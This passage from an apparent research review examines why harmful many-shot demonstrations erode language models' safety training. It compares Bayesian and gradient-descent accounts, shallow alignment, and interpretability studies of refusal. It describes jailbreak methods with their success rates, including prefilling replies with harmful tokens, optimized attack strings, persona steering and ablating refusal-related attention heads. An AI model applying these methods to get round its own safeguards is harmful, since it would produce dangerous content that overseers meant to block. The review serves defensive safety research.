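
Another of their experiments makes it harder to argue that examples only select something the model already knows. Models learned to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, a distinction that could not have been in the training data. A Bayesian can reply that pretraining supplied the general idea of distinguishing authors by style and the examples filled in the details. But if "selecting a behavior" includes working out new details, it is hard to distinguish from learning.

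de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but generalizes poorly to unseen tasks. In a large set of experiments, accuracy varied between tasks that were formally similar, and models relied on regularities in the prompt. This is awkward for the idea that models run a general-purpose learning algorithm. It is less awkward for a Bayesian account with strong priors, because two tasks can have the same formal structure and still differ in how often anything like them appears in ordinary text.

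### Versions that allow for order

Both theories can explain why the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent can take a separate step after each example, so that later steps partly undo earlier ones. A Bayesian learner can allow for the possibility that the source of the text changes partway through.

Shen and colleagues tested two common kinds of step-by-step gradient descent, SGD and Adam. Both were sensitive to the order of the examples, but much less so than in-context learning. This is evidence against in-context learning working like the particular versions they ran, but it does not exclude step-by-step gradient descent in general, because larger steps or fewer passes through the examples would make order matter more.

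For coin flips, the two answers turn out to be nearly the same calculation. If p is the ordinary Bayesian's estimate after t flips, and x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the next flip changes the estimate to

new estimate = p + (x − p)/(t + 3)

This update is also a step of gradient descent on the error ½(p − x)², with a step size of 1/(t + 3). After 7 heads in 10 flips, both calculations move the estimate from 0.667 to 0.692 if the next flip is a head. The order of the flips doesn't affect the final estimate because the step size shrinks in this way.

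If the step size stays constant instead, recent flips count for more. After the first few flips, a constant step size of 1 − γ gives the same predictions as the forgetful Bayesian. Llama 3.1 8B's γ of 0.88 corresponds to a step size of 0.12. No measurement of coin-flip predictions could show which description is right.

The order argument doesn't rule out these versions of the theories, but they are harder to refute because each adds a number that researchers can choose after seeing the data. The fitted values of γ differ widely between models, and neither theory predicted them.

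The choice matters a great deal for harmful demonstrations. Suppose each demonstration provides 1.5 nats of evidence for compliance, and its contribution shrinks by a factor γ with every later one. The total can then never exceed 1.5/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.88 that is 12.5 nats, enough to overcome a prior of 1 in 10,000, or −9.2 nats. With 0.47 it is only 2.8 nats, so demonstrations would never outweigh the safety training, however many there were. (This assumes that the prior itself does not fade, as it does in the formula that Gupta and colleagues fitted.)

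Forgetting could therefore explain why compliance levels off in some models. But it must be slower for harmful demonstrations than it was for most of the coin flips, because the late rise in Claude 2.0's compliance, beyond 128 demonstrations, would require a γ of roughly 0.99. A Bayesian could reasonably reply that a coin that changes halfway gives a reason to forget, unlike a uniform run of dialogues. The theory then needs a rule for how γ depends on the text. It would become testable if researchers estimated γ from the effect of order and used it to predict how compliance grows with the number of demonstrations.

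### What the model computes and how

The coin example shows that the two accounts can both be true, since Bayesian inference can describe what a model computes and gradient descent can describe how. Linear regression is another example. If the prior for the weight is a bell curve around zero and the noise is also bell-shaped, the best Bayesian prediction uses the weight that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent on that sum reaches the same weight after enough steps.

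So Bayesian-looking predictions are not evidence against a gradient-like mechanism. Dherin and colleagues showed that the effect of context can be rewritten exactly as a change in weights, but this doesn't favor either account because it holds whatever the model predicts. To distinguish a model that fits its examples by gradient descent from one that draws on pretrained expectations, researchers have to test cases where the examples don't determine the answer, or examine the network's internals.

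In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same classification task. Each example was a pair of numbers from 0 to 99 with one of two nonsense labels, and a straight line through the grid of pairs separated the labels. They gave Llama 3 8B up to 200 examples per label, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data in the same order, and then tested it on all 10,000 pairs.

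Learning from the prompt and fine-tuning gave similar accuracy but different mistakes. When the model learned from the prompt, its decision boundary tilted toward the diagonal, as if it were partly answering which number was larger. The tilt was weaker after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the middle-layer activations collapse into two opposite groups, one for each label, whereas with examples in the prompt they still reflected the particular numbers. Qwen3-8B's activations showed the same difference.

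Confavreux and colleagues conclude that in-context learning looks more like inference from pretrained priors than literal gradient descent. Their results are good evidence against treating demonstrations as fine-tuning of the whole model, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model within the activations, which need not collapse the activations in the same way. The link between the activations and the mistakes is also only a correlation.

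Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, describe how fine-tuned models can fail at simple reversals of the facts they were trained on. Ghosh, Das and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, call the results of earlier comparisons between the two kinds of learning mixed and inconclusive, and blame inconsistent experimental setups. The matched design of Confavreux and colleagues avoids part of that problem but covers a narrow family of tasks.

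One of their results is difficult for any account that ignores order. When the two labels strictly alternated in the prompt, the model gave every new pair of numbers the next label in the pattern, even if the prompt had shown that pair with the other label. A pattern eight labels long had little or no effect. A Bayesian account can explain this if alternation is one of the hypotheses, because alternation predicts nearly every label from the start, while the model has to learn the boundary from the examples.

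In a run of harmful demonstrations, the assistant complies every time. A model could continue this even simpler pattern without considering the requests. This may explain some of the effect, but it cannot explain Dai and Patel's finding that benign demonstrations, in which the assistant also always complies, made Llama and Gemma refuse more.

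## Shallow alignment, or safety concentrated in a reply's first tokens

The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts describe how demonstrations push a model toward compliance. Shallow alignment concerns what they push against.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call a model's alignment shallow if training changed the base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to start a basic refusal. A deeply aligned model could still refuse after starting a harmful reply.

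Because a reply's probability is a product, training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering a single factor. Suppose we split a reply into an opening and everything after it:

| Model | Complying opening | Keeps complying after that | Full harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Shallow training | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Shallow training, opening restored | 60% | 90% | 54% |
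| Deep training | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Deep training, opening restored | 60% | 5% | 3% |

Both tuned models would look safe in an ordinary test. They differ only when something makes the reply start by complying, after which the shallow model behaves just like its base model.

### Measuring depth token by token

To find out how deep training goes, researchers compare a tuned model with its base model at each position in a reply. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

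KL = sum over possible next tokens of p(tuned) × ln[p(tuned)/p(base)]

Suppose a reply can start with only one of two words, one refusing and one complying. The base model gives the refusing word a probability of 40% and the complying word 60%, while the tuned model gives them 99% and 1%. The divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.40) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.60), or about 0.86 nats. If the base model gives two candidate words at a later position 60% and 40%, and the tuned model gives them 62% and 38%, the divergence there is less than 0.001 nats.

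Qi and colleagues measured this for the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer. In both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the answers than later.

The difference between a tuned model and its base can be expected to shrink somewhat over a reply, because any two competent models tend to predict the same next word once a text is well under way. But in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions stayed different from its base throughout the reply.

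Qi and colleagues also tested whether changing only the opening of a reply could make a model look safe. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. This shows that training could pass an ordinary safety test by changing only the opening, but it doesn't show that actual safety training changes nothing else.

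The opposite test, which starts the reply with tokens from a harmful answer, is more direct. With the first five tokens supplied, the Llama chat model produced harmful output 42% of the time, whereas it almost never did without them. The rate was 56% with 20 tokens and 57% with 40. This leveling off fits poorly with a strict reading of the theory. The model still avoided harmful output 43% of the time after 40 harmful tokens, so either training had some effect at that depth or even the base model would not always have continued the harmful answer.

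The related superficial alignment hypothesis concerns what fine-tuning teaches. Chunting Zhou and colleagues, who tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, proposed it in 2023. As Zhao and colleagues summarize it, a model acquires all its capabilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning only makes them easier to access. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) studied this by checking how highly the base model ranks each token that the tuned model picks. The hypothesis could hold even when alignment isn't concentrated in the first tokens, because training could teach a model nothing new and still change its behavior at every position, as instruction tuning seems to have done to Mistral.

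### Training a model to turn back

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests, together with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. Half the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

This tuning raised the divergence from the base model at later positions. When the reply began with five tokens of harmful text, harmful output fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Tuning also helped against attacks that don't alter the reply directly, such as one that optimizes the wording of the request, where harmful output fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model stayed nearly as useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment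 with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) likewise found that such data made models more robust, though it helped DPO less than supervised methods.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested the remedy at much greater depths. They started replies with long harmful passages and checked whether the model refused within the next 50 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests. A version trained to refuse partway through a reply refused 47% to 61% of the time. The training evidently helps even a long way into a reply, but refusal still depends on depth.

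The same study found that a model's activations still contain information about whether a reply is harmful, even when the model has stopped refusing. The researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and trained a simple classifier on the model's activations there. It distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families, but did much worse on activations from the last ordinary token. Inserting the marker also made well-aligned models start refusing again. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the marker, but over 95% of the time with it, even after 500 harmful tokens.

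Shallow alignment therefore fairly describes what these models write, but not everything they represent. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that safety training affected the later positions, since a base model might also represent a text as harmful. The renewed refusals are better evidence of what safety training did, and they suggest that it tied refusal to the start of a turn and only weakly to the recognition of harm.

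### Why training might stop at the opening

The training data partly explain why safety is concentrated in a reply's first tokens. People who refuse do so at once, so supervised examples almost never show an assistant starting to answer and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly all of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful continuation that could lower its reward.

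*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proves that if a base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once a reply is under way, later tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient at the start of training, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.1 and a later token 0.99, the gradient is 90 times larger on the first token.

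The paper's measurements match that assumption only loosely. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, a token's gradient is still about half its maximum, and a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, so the later tokens together might outweigh the first few. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that gradients concentrate early, but attributes this to early tokens' influence on every later prediction.

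The penalty for drifting from the starting model may also contribute, and *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the causes. As *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains, a reply's total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the replies that the tuned model writes. Changing only the opening adds little to this total. In the example above, it adds 0.86 nats at the opening and almost nothing afterwards, because the base model can finish a refusal by itself.

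But the penalty still allows deeper change. Ideal training multiplies the odds of refusing by roughly the same factor at every point in the reply, provided that a reply that starts to comply and then turns back scores as well as an immediate refusal. Cutting the chance of a complying opening from 60% to 1% takes a factor of about 150. If the base model turns back once in 1,000 times after a complying opening, the same factor raises that rate to 13%. Even ideal training would therefore be fairly shallow, because it starts from a model that rarely turns back. Real training may not reach 13%, because it seldom samples replies in which turning back would raise the score.

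### From opening tokens to demonstrations

Qi and colleagues use shallow alignment to explain several ways of breaking safety training, but none of their reported tests used demonstrations. The explanation extends to demonstrations only if they make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying, a condition that is often left out. They don't have to affect the rest of the reply, because the tuned model is already close to its base model there.

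Experiments with harmless demonstrations on base models suggest that the opening is where demonstrations do most of their work. Zhao and colleagues found that three demonstrations changed Mistral-7B's predictions substantially only for the first few tokens, after which the divergence fell to about zero. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, saw a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B. They then took the demonstrations away after the model had written ten tokens. The table gives the rate at which an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model:

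| Base model | No demonstrations | Demonstrations throughout | Demonstrations for ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.7% | 42.5% | 42.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 33.7% | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.3% | 62.0% | 62.8% |

Demonstrations made Llama-2-13B safer, and using them for only ten tokens gave nearly the whole benefit. On a five-point safety scale, the model scored 1.9 without demonstrations, 4.1 with them throughout, and 4.0 with them for ten tokens.

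In answers written as lists, however, the influence of the demonstrations rose again at the start of each item. This could matter for harmful requests, many of which ask for step-by-step instructions.

The results also don't rule out an effect of demonstrations on later tokens. No effect would appear there if the model would have written the same continuation without them. A deeply aligned model would also resist at later tokens, and demonstrations might weaken that resistance too. The 3% in the first table assumes that demonstrations shift only the opening, so it is a best case for deep training.

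The evidence is thinner for safety-tuned models. Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B's chat version 50 harmful requests, and every refusal began with the same token. When they disguised the requests with an attack and added demonstrations of refusal as a defense, 98% of refusals began with that token. The demonstrations thus seem to bring back the usual opening, though counting first tokens doesn't show how the probabilities changed. Gu and colleagues also built a defense that makes each reply start with a token that normally begins the model's refusals. They report that it substantially reduced harmful output across the eight kinds of attack they tested, one of which uses harmful demonstrations.

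No published study appears to have measured how harmful demonstrations change a safety-tuned model's probabilities token by token, or tested the remedy of Qi and colleagues against such demonstrations. Both would be easy with open models. Testing the remedy would require a control, because half of the remedy's safety examples are ordinary refusals, which might lower the prior probability of compliance without making the alignment deeper. The closest result is from Ackerman and Panickssery, who trained a model to behave properly after a run of bad replies rather than partway through one. After this training, adding demonstrations changed the model's behavior little.

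Fine-tuning experiments give this theory some indirect support. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and six training steps raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. In a related experiment, a training objective that strongly restrained changes to the first five tokens held the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for standard fine-tuning. If demonstrations work like training steps, they should also act mainly on a reply's first tokens.

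### What shallowness leaves unexplained

Shallow alignment doesn't explain why demonstrations make a model more likely to comply, or why this effect grows so regularly with their number. In the personality tests, the model answered only yes or no, so there were no later tokens that safety training could have left unchanged, yet the answers still followed a power law. The base model behind Claude 2.0 also followed a power law on harmless tasks, where safety training played no part.

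The opening doesn't always determine whether the model complies, either. Llama-3.1-8B often copied a willing phrase from its demonstrations and then refused. A defender of the theory could reasonably say that the decision comes a few words later, but would then need to define "the first few tokens" in a way that doesn't depend on where the reply turned into a refusal.

Shallow alignment fits well with the Bayesian account, because a change in the prior alone would look shallow. Suppose training cuts the prior probability of a compliant assistant from 60% to 1%, and a complying opening is 1,000 times more likely from a compliant assistant than from a refusing one. After that opening, the probability of a compliant assistant is 99.9% for the base model and 91% for the tuned model, so the gap between them has shrunk from 59 percentage points to about nine. Nearly all the token-by-token divergence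 would therefore be at the start of the reply. The measurements by Qi and colleagues cannot distinguish between training that changed only the prior, leaving the base model's knowledge alone, and training that taught a separate habit of opening with a refusal.

### Models that reason before they answer

The theory is based on models that start their reply immediately. Many current models first write a long chain of reasoning, so the first tokens they produce are not the start of the reply. In principle, they could recognize a harmful request while reasoning and refuse it, even if they were initially inclined to comply.

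*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that reasoning usually didn't change whether Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B refused a request. A simple classifier trained on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) of 76% to 88%. When the reasoning was cut off after a fifth of its length, several replies sampled from that point mostly agreed with one another. Reasoning changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and it didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

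They acknowledge that early predictability is not always a fault, since many requests are clear from the start. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examined less clear requests, which a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, while in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome emerged more gradually. The two studies are compatible if reasoning matters mostly for borderline requests. The Llama result looks like shallow alignment at the start of the reasoning rather than the start of the reply.

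*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a third pattern, which fits the shallow-alignment account less neatly. Several partly aligned reasoning models keep a strong internal refusal signal while they reason, then lose it abruptly at the fixed tokens that end the reasoning. The weak point in those models is just before the reply, not at the beginning of the output.

More reasoning seems to help against some attacks. Zaremba and colleagues found that it made wrong arithmetic examples less effective, and Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, extended the general benefit to smaller open models. They also found that the benefit reverses when attackers have access to the reasoning. Demonstrations hardly affected one model in Dai and Patel's tests, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies. This resistance may not come from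 the reasoning itself. Ri and colleagues could predict GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes from its first reasoning token about as well as they could for the other models, so the training may simply have strengthened the model's initial inclination.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use shallowness deliberately, training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. In the version that rewards a correct decision, the share of safe replies to attacks spread over several turns rose from 60% to 90% in Llama and from 46% to 93% in Qwen. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous also rose, from 10% to 20% in Llama and from 7% to 26% in Qwen.

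The divergence this training produced was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. It was measured against the same chat model before the new training, so it excludes the effects of earlier safety training. The decision mattered more than the assessment. When the researchers removed the decision and kept the assessment, the Llama model became less safe against human attackers than it had been before the new training. Safety in these models still depends on a short stretch near the start of the output, so although they are much safer, their alignment is not deep in Qi and colleagues' sense. Nobody has checked whether a run of harmful demonstrations would bias the assessment the way it biases an opening.

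## What demonstrations change inside the model, layer by layer

When a model answers a harmful request after 64 demonstrations, it may still represent the request as harmful. Researchers can't tell from the compliance rate, so they have to read the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to, and then change it to see whether the output changes.

### Reading activations and changing them

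A model's final step turns the last layer's vector into next-token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's vector, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

A linear probe is a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers often report its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

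Both methods find only correlations. To test for a cause, researchers can set a component's output to zero (ablation), add a vector to the model's activations (steering), or copy an activation from the run on one input into the run on another (activation patching). *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, uses patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find which layers affect refusal.

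The accounts of in-context learning lead to different expectations about what such tests should find:

| Account | What harmful demonstrations should change inside the model |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | A signal for the kind of assistant speaking should grow with the evidence |
| Persona | That signal should also affect answers on unrelated subjects |
| Implicit gradient descent | Activations should move as they would after training on the same examples |
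| Shallow alignment | The change should matter most just before the reply begins |

None of them requires the model to lose track of whether a request is harmful.

### Where false demonstrations take effect

The founding study in this area, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), examined false labels rather than refusals. It tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. The models saw up to 40 demonstrations, then classified texts from 14 datasets by sentiment, topic and similar properties. In the false condition, the researchers rotated the demonstrations' labels consistently, so every positive review might be labeled "negative".

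GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct demonstrations and 37.4% with false ones. The model was following the false pattern rather than just getting confused. On tasks with more than two labels, its tendency to choose the rotated label doubled over 40 demonstrations.

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to compare accuracy with correct and false demonstrations at each layer. Accuracy was similar in early layers, then diverged at what they call a critical layer, which in GPT-J lay between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy fell if the demonstrations were false. On all but one dataset, GPT-J's prediction at layer 16 was more accurate than the full model's. The other ten models showed the same general pattern.

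The researchers then removed parts of the late layers. Besides attention, each layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part that processes each position separately. Accuracy with false demonstrations changed as follows:

| Model | Full model | Late attention removed | Late MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

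Late attention clearly matters in GPT-J and probably in GPT2-XL. The differences in GPT-NeoX are smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points, so the evidence for attention comes mostly from GPT-J.

Each layer has several attention heads, which can attend to different things. Halawi and colleagues searched for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. They used a toy dataset to pick the top five in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. Ablating these five narrowed the gap between correct and false demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets, with only a small loss when the demonstrations were correct. Ablating five random heads barely helped. The chosen heads also raised the false label's score much more than the correct label's, as expected of heads that copy.

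The study began from the conjecture that a model internally represents the right answer but copies the wrong one, and its results support this only partly. When GPT-J's layers after 16 were removed, accuracy was 64.0% with correct demonstrations and 47.7% with false ones, so more than half of the final gap was already present by layer 16. The five heads also leave about 60% of the gap unexplained, though some of that may come from the method, because setting a head to zero can put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

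In a further test, the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with the letters A and B, and predictions from the early layers were no better than chance. This suggests that the early layers' accuracy depended on what the labels meant, which the model had learned in pretraining, while the late layers followed the examples. The result fits a Bayesian account in which evidence overrides a prior, but a series of gradient steps in the late layers would look much the same.

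### Attention heads that compete with refusal

The same kind of copying could make refusals less likely. Late heads might attend to the complying replies in the demonstrations and make the model more likely to open its reply in a similar way, while its underlying tendency to refuse stayed as strong as before. No published study appears to have tested this by ablating such heads on prompts that contain harmful demonstrations.

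The nearest result involves a required answer format. Models often refuse open questions about hazardous knowledge but answer the same questions when the prompt requires a single letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) ablated the late attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that push toward the answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and a measure of refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. The letter heads were evidently suppressing some refusal, but ablating them did not restore most of it, and restored even less in Qwen3-8B.

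In reasoning models, refusal can drop suddenly before the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* likewise traced part of this drop to a small share of attention heads that suppress refusal.

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues examined seven kinds of attack on five chat models and found cases where agreement rose without refusal falling. In Llama-2-7B, they identified the attention head that contributed most to refusing and the one that contributed most to agreeing. An attack that adds an optimized string of characters left the refusing head at its normal strength but raised the agreeing head from about zero to 98% of its usual level on safe requests. Other attacks weakened the refusing head as well. None of the seven seems to have used example exchanges; even the class they call demonstration-based appears to set a request in a fictional scene instead.

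### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so this difference mixes information about whether the request is harmful with information about whether the model is about to refuse.

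Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. To tell them apart, they studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the model's representations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow a request and mark the start of the assistant's turn. At the end of the request, the representations of harmful requests that the model answered lay near those of harmful requests it refused, but at the end of the template they lay near those of harmless requests it answered.

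In a causal test, the researchers also asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally didn't change it.

The result for harmfulness is strong because pushing toward harm produced an agreeing word. The result for refusal is weaker because the refusal direction favors words such as "No" anyway, so an unchanged "No" doesn't prove that the model's judgment of harm stayed the same. A reader similarly objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may indeed be shallow and directly elicit refusing words.

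The attacks they studied used added strings, persuasion and templates, not demonstrations.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made the same comparison on a larger scale, using failures caused by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. They trained their probes on the original models and then froze them to test whether the information could still be read in the original way. Newly trained probes would show only that it was still somewhere in the activations.

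At the end of the request, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the probe's median separation between the two kinds of request was 38% of the original in versions whose compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, and 87% in the others.

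Separation here is the distance between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. If harmful requests originally average 1.0 and harmless ones 0, with a spread of 0.1, the separation is 10. If the distance then shrinks to 0.53 and the spread grows to 0.13, the separation falls to about 4. These changes are close to the typical ones Cao and colleagues measured. A probe could still rank nearly every harmful request above every harmless one, but with the old threshold it missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

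Fine-tuning also disturbs this position in ways unrelated to harm. A probe for request length kept 72% of its separation there when refusal survived and 58% when refusal weakened. But the harm separation followed refusal much more closely. In all eight models, every version whose refusal had weakened kept less of the harm separation than every version whose refusal had not.

### Which parts of the network write the refusal

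A model has to turn recognition of harm into refusing words somewhere between the request and the reply. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, looked for the place in 18 pairs of base and chat models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They used probes to measure how well each component's output distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. For refusal, they used the logit lens to calculate

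refusal score = log(total probability of refusing words / total probability of complying words)

before and after each component adds its output. Suppose the reading gives refusing words 10% and complying words 40% before an MLP, and the reverse after it. The score rises from −1.4 to 1.4, so the MLP has added 2.8 nats in favor of refusal. The researchers then subtracted the average effect on harmless prompts, since a component that favors refusal on every prompt isn't responding to harm.

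Attention outputs indicated harmfulness more clearly than MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did, mostly near the end of the network. Post-training strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal in every base-chat pair, but did not systematically make the harmfulness signal clearer. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution in base models and 64% in chat models.

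Part of this late concentration could come from the logit lens itself, which reads words, and a network's last layers are where it prepares to output words. That can't explain the change from 23% to 64%, however, because Weng and colleagues used the same reading on base and chat models. (They did measure the two at slightly different positions. When they used identical inputs and positions for six pairs, the MLPs' contribution still rose in all six, though the pattern over layers varied.)

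Patching gave some causal support. Changing early attention shifted the final refusal score, and restoring the later MLPs' original outputs removed much more of that shift than restoring later attention did.

In six models that can reason before answering, harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs' push toward refusal stayed weak until just before the answer. This result fits shallow alignment well. Safety training seems to have added little to the models' recognition of harm, but it seems to have added a strong push toward refusal at one point in the output.

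Weng and colleagues did not test harmful demonstrations, but their results still limit how demonstrations could work. Only attention can carry information from the demonstrations to the reply, so the demonstrations must either change the input to the late MLPs or add a competing signal through late attention, as the copying heads in GPT-J do.

### Refusal signals that survive an attack

Yin, Han and Li (2026) included many-shot prompts among the attacks they used in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. From about 10,000 attempts on two Llama chat models, they kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. They pooled the attack types, so their results don't isolate the effect of demonstrations.

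Under attack, some early-layer heads that normally support refusal became much less active, while others in the middle layers stayed active or became more active. Suppressing eight of the early heads on ordinary harmful requests raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to over 95%. Losing those heads is therefore enough to cause compliance, though Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

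*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found much weaker effects from single heads. Patching one head at a time reversed at most 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless requests and none of 10 refusals of harmful ones. The findings are compatible if refusal depends on several heads together.

Yin and colleagues call the surviving activity "robust harmful features", but they measured it along the refusal direction, which they took from layer 12 in Llama-3-8B. According to *HARC*, the harmfulness and refusal directions in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and differ most in the late layers. The surviving activity could therefore be recognition of harm, an early tendency to refuse, or both. Selection also partly explains why one group of heads stayed active, since the researchers defined the group by how its heads responded to attacks.

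### Refusal and persona

The persona account depends on a link between the character a model adopts and whether it refuses. Zhong and Li (2026) tested for this link in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They extracted a compliant-persona direction by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions to be the opposite, then steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by adding it to their activations on 313 harmful requests.

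Llama's refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of its replies complied and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degraded, so much of the drop came from damage to the model. Qwen's refusals fell from 69% to 32%. The persona and refusal directions were nearly at right angles (cosine similarities of −0.18 and −0.28), which makes it unlikely that one simply cancels the other, though a strong push along one could still have a small direct effect on the other.

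Zhong and Li put most weight on a test in which they added the persona direction and then removed it at the same layer. Removing it restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. However, removing the direction at the layer where they had added it mainly undid their own intervention. Removing it two layers later is more informative, and this restored refusals to 85.9%. Removing it four layers later restored them to only 49.8%, presumably because the layers in between had already acted on the persona signal.

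The results show that a strong persona signal in the late layers can block refusal, but the direction came from instructions, so it's still unclear whether demonstrations produce such a signal. Researchers could check by measuring how far harmful demonstrations move activations along the same direction. Because the Bayesian account treats steering as a change of prior, they could also test whether that movement grows in step with the log-odds of compliance.

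### When recognition fails as well

Some attacks weaken the model's recognition of harm. *HARC* compared three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the model a rule-breaking character lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Rewriting the request did the opposite, and hiding it in code lowered both signals. Once the model began to write a harmful reply, the harm signal returned strongly for the character and rewriting attacks and moderately for the code attack.

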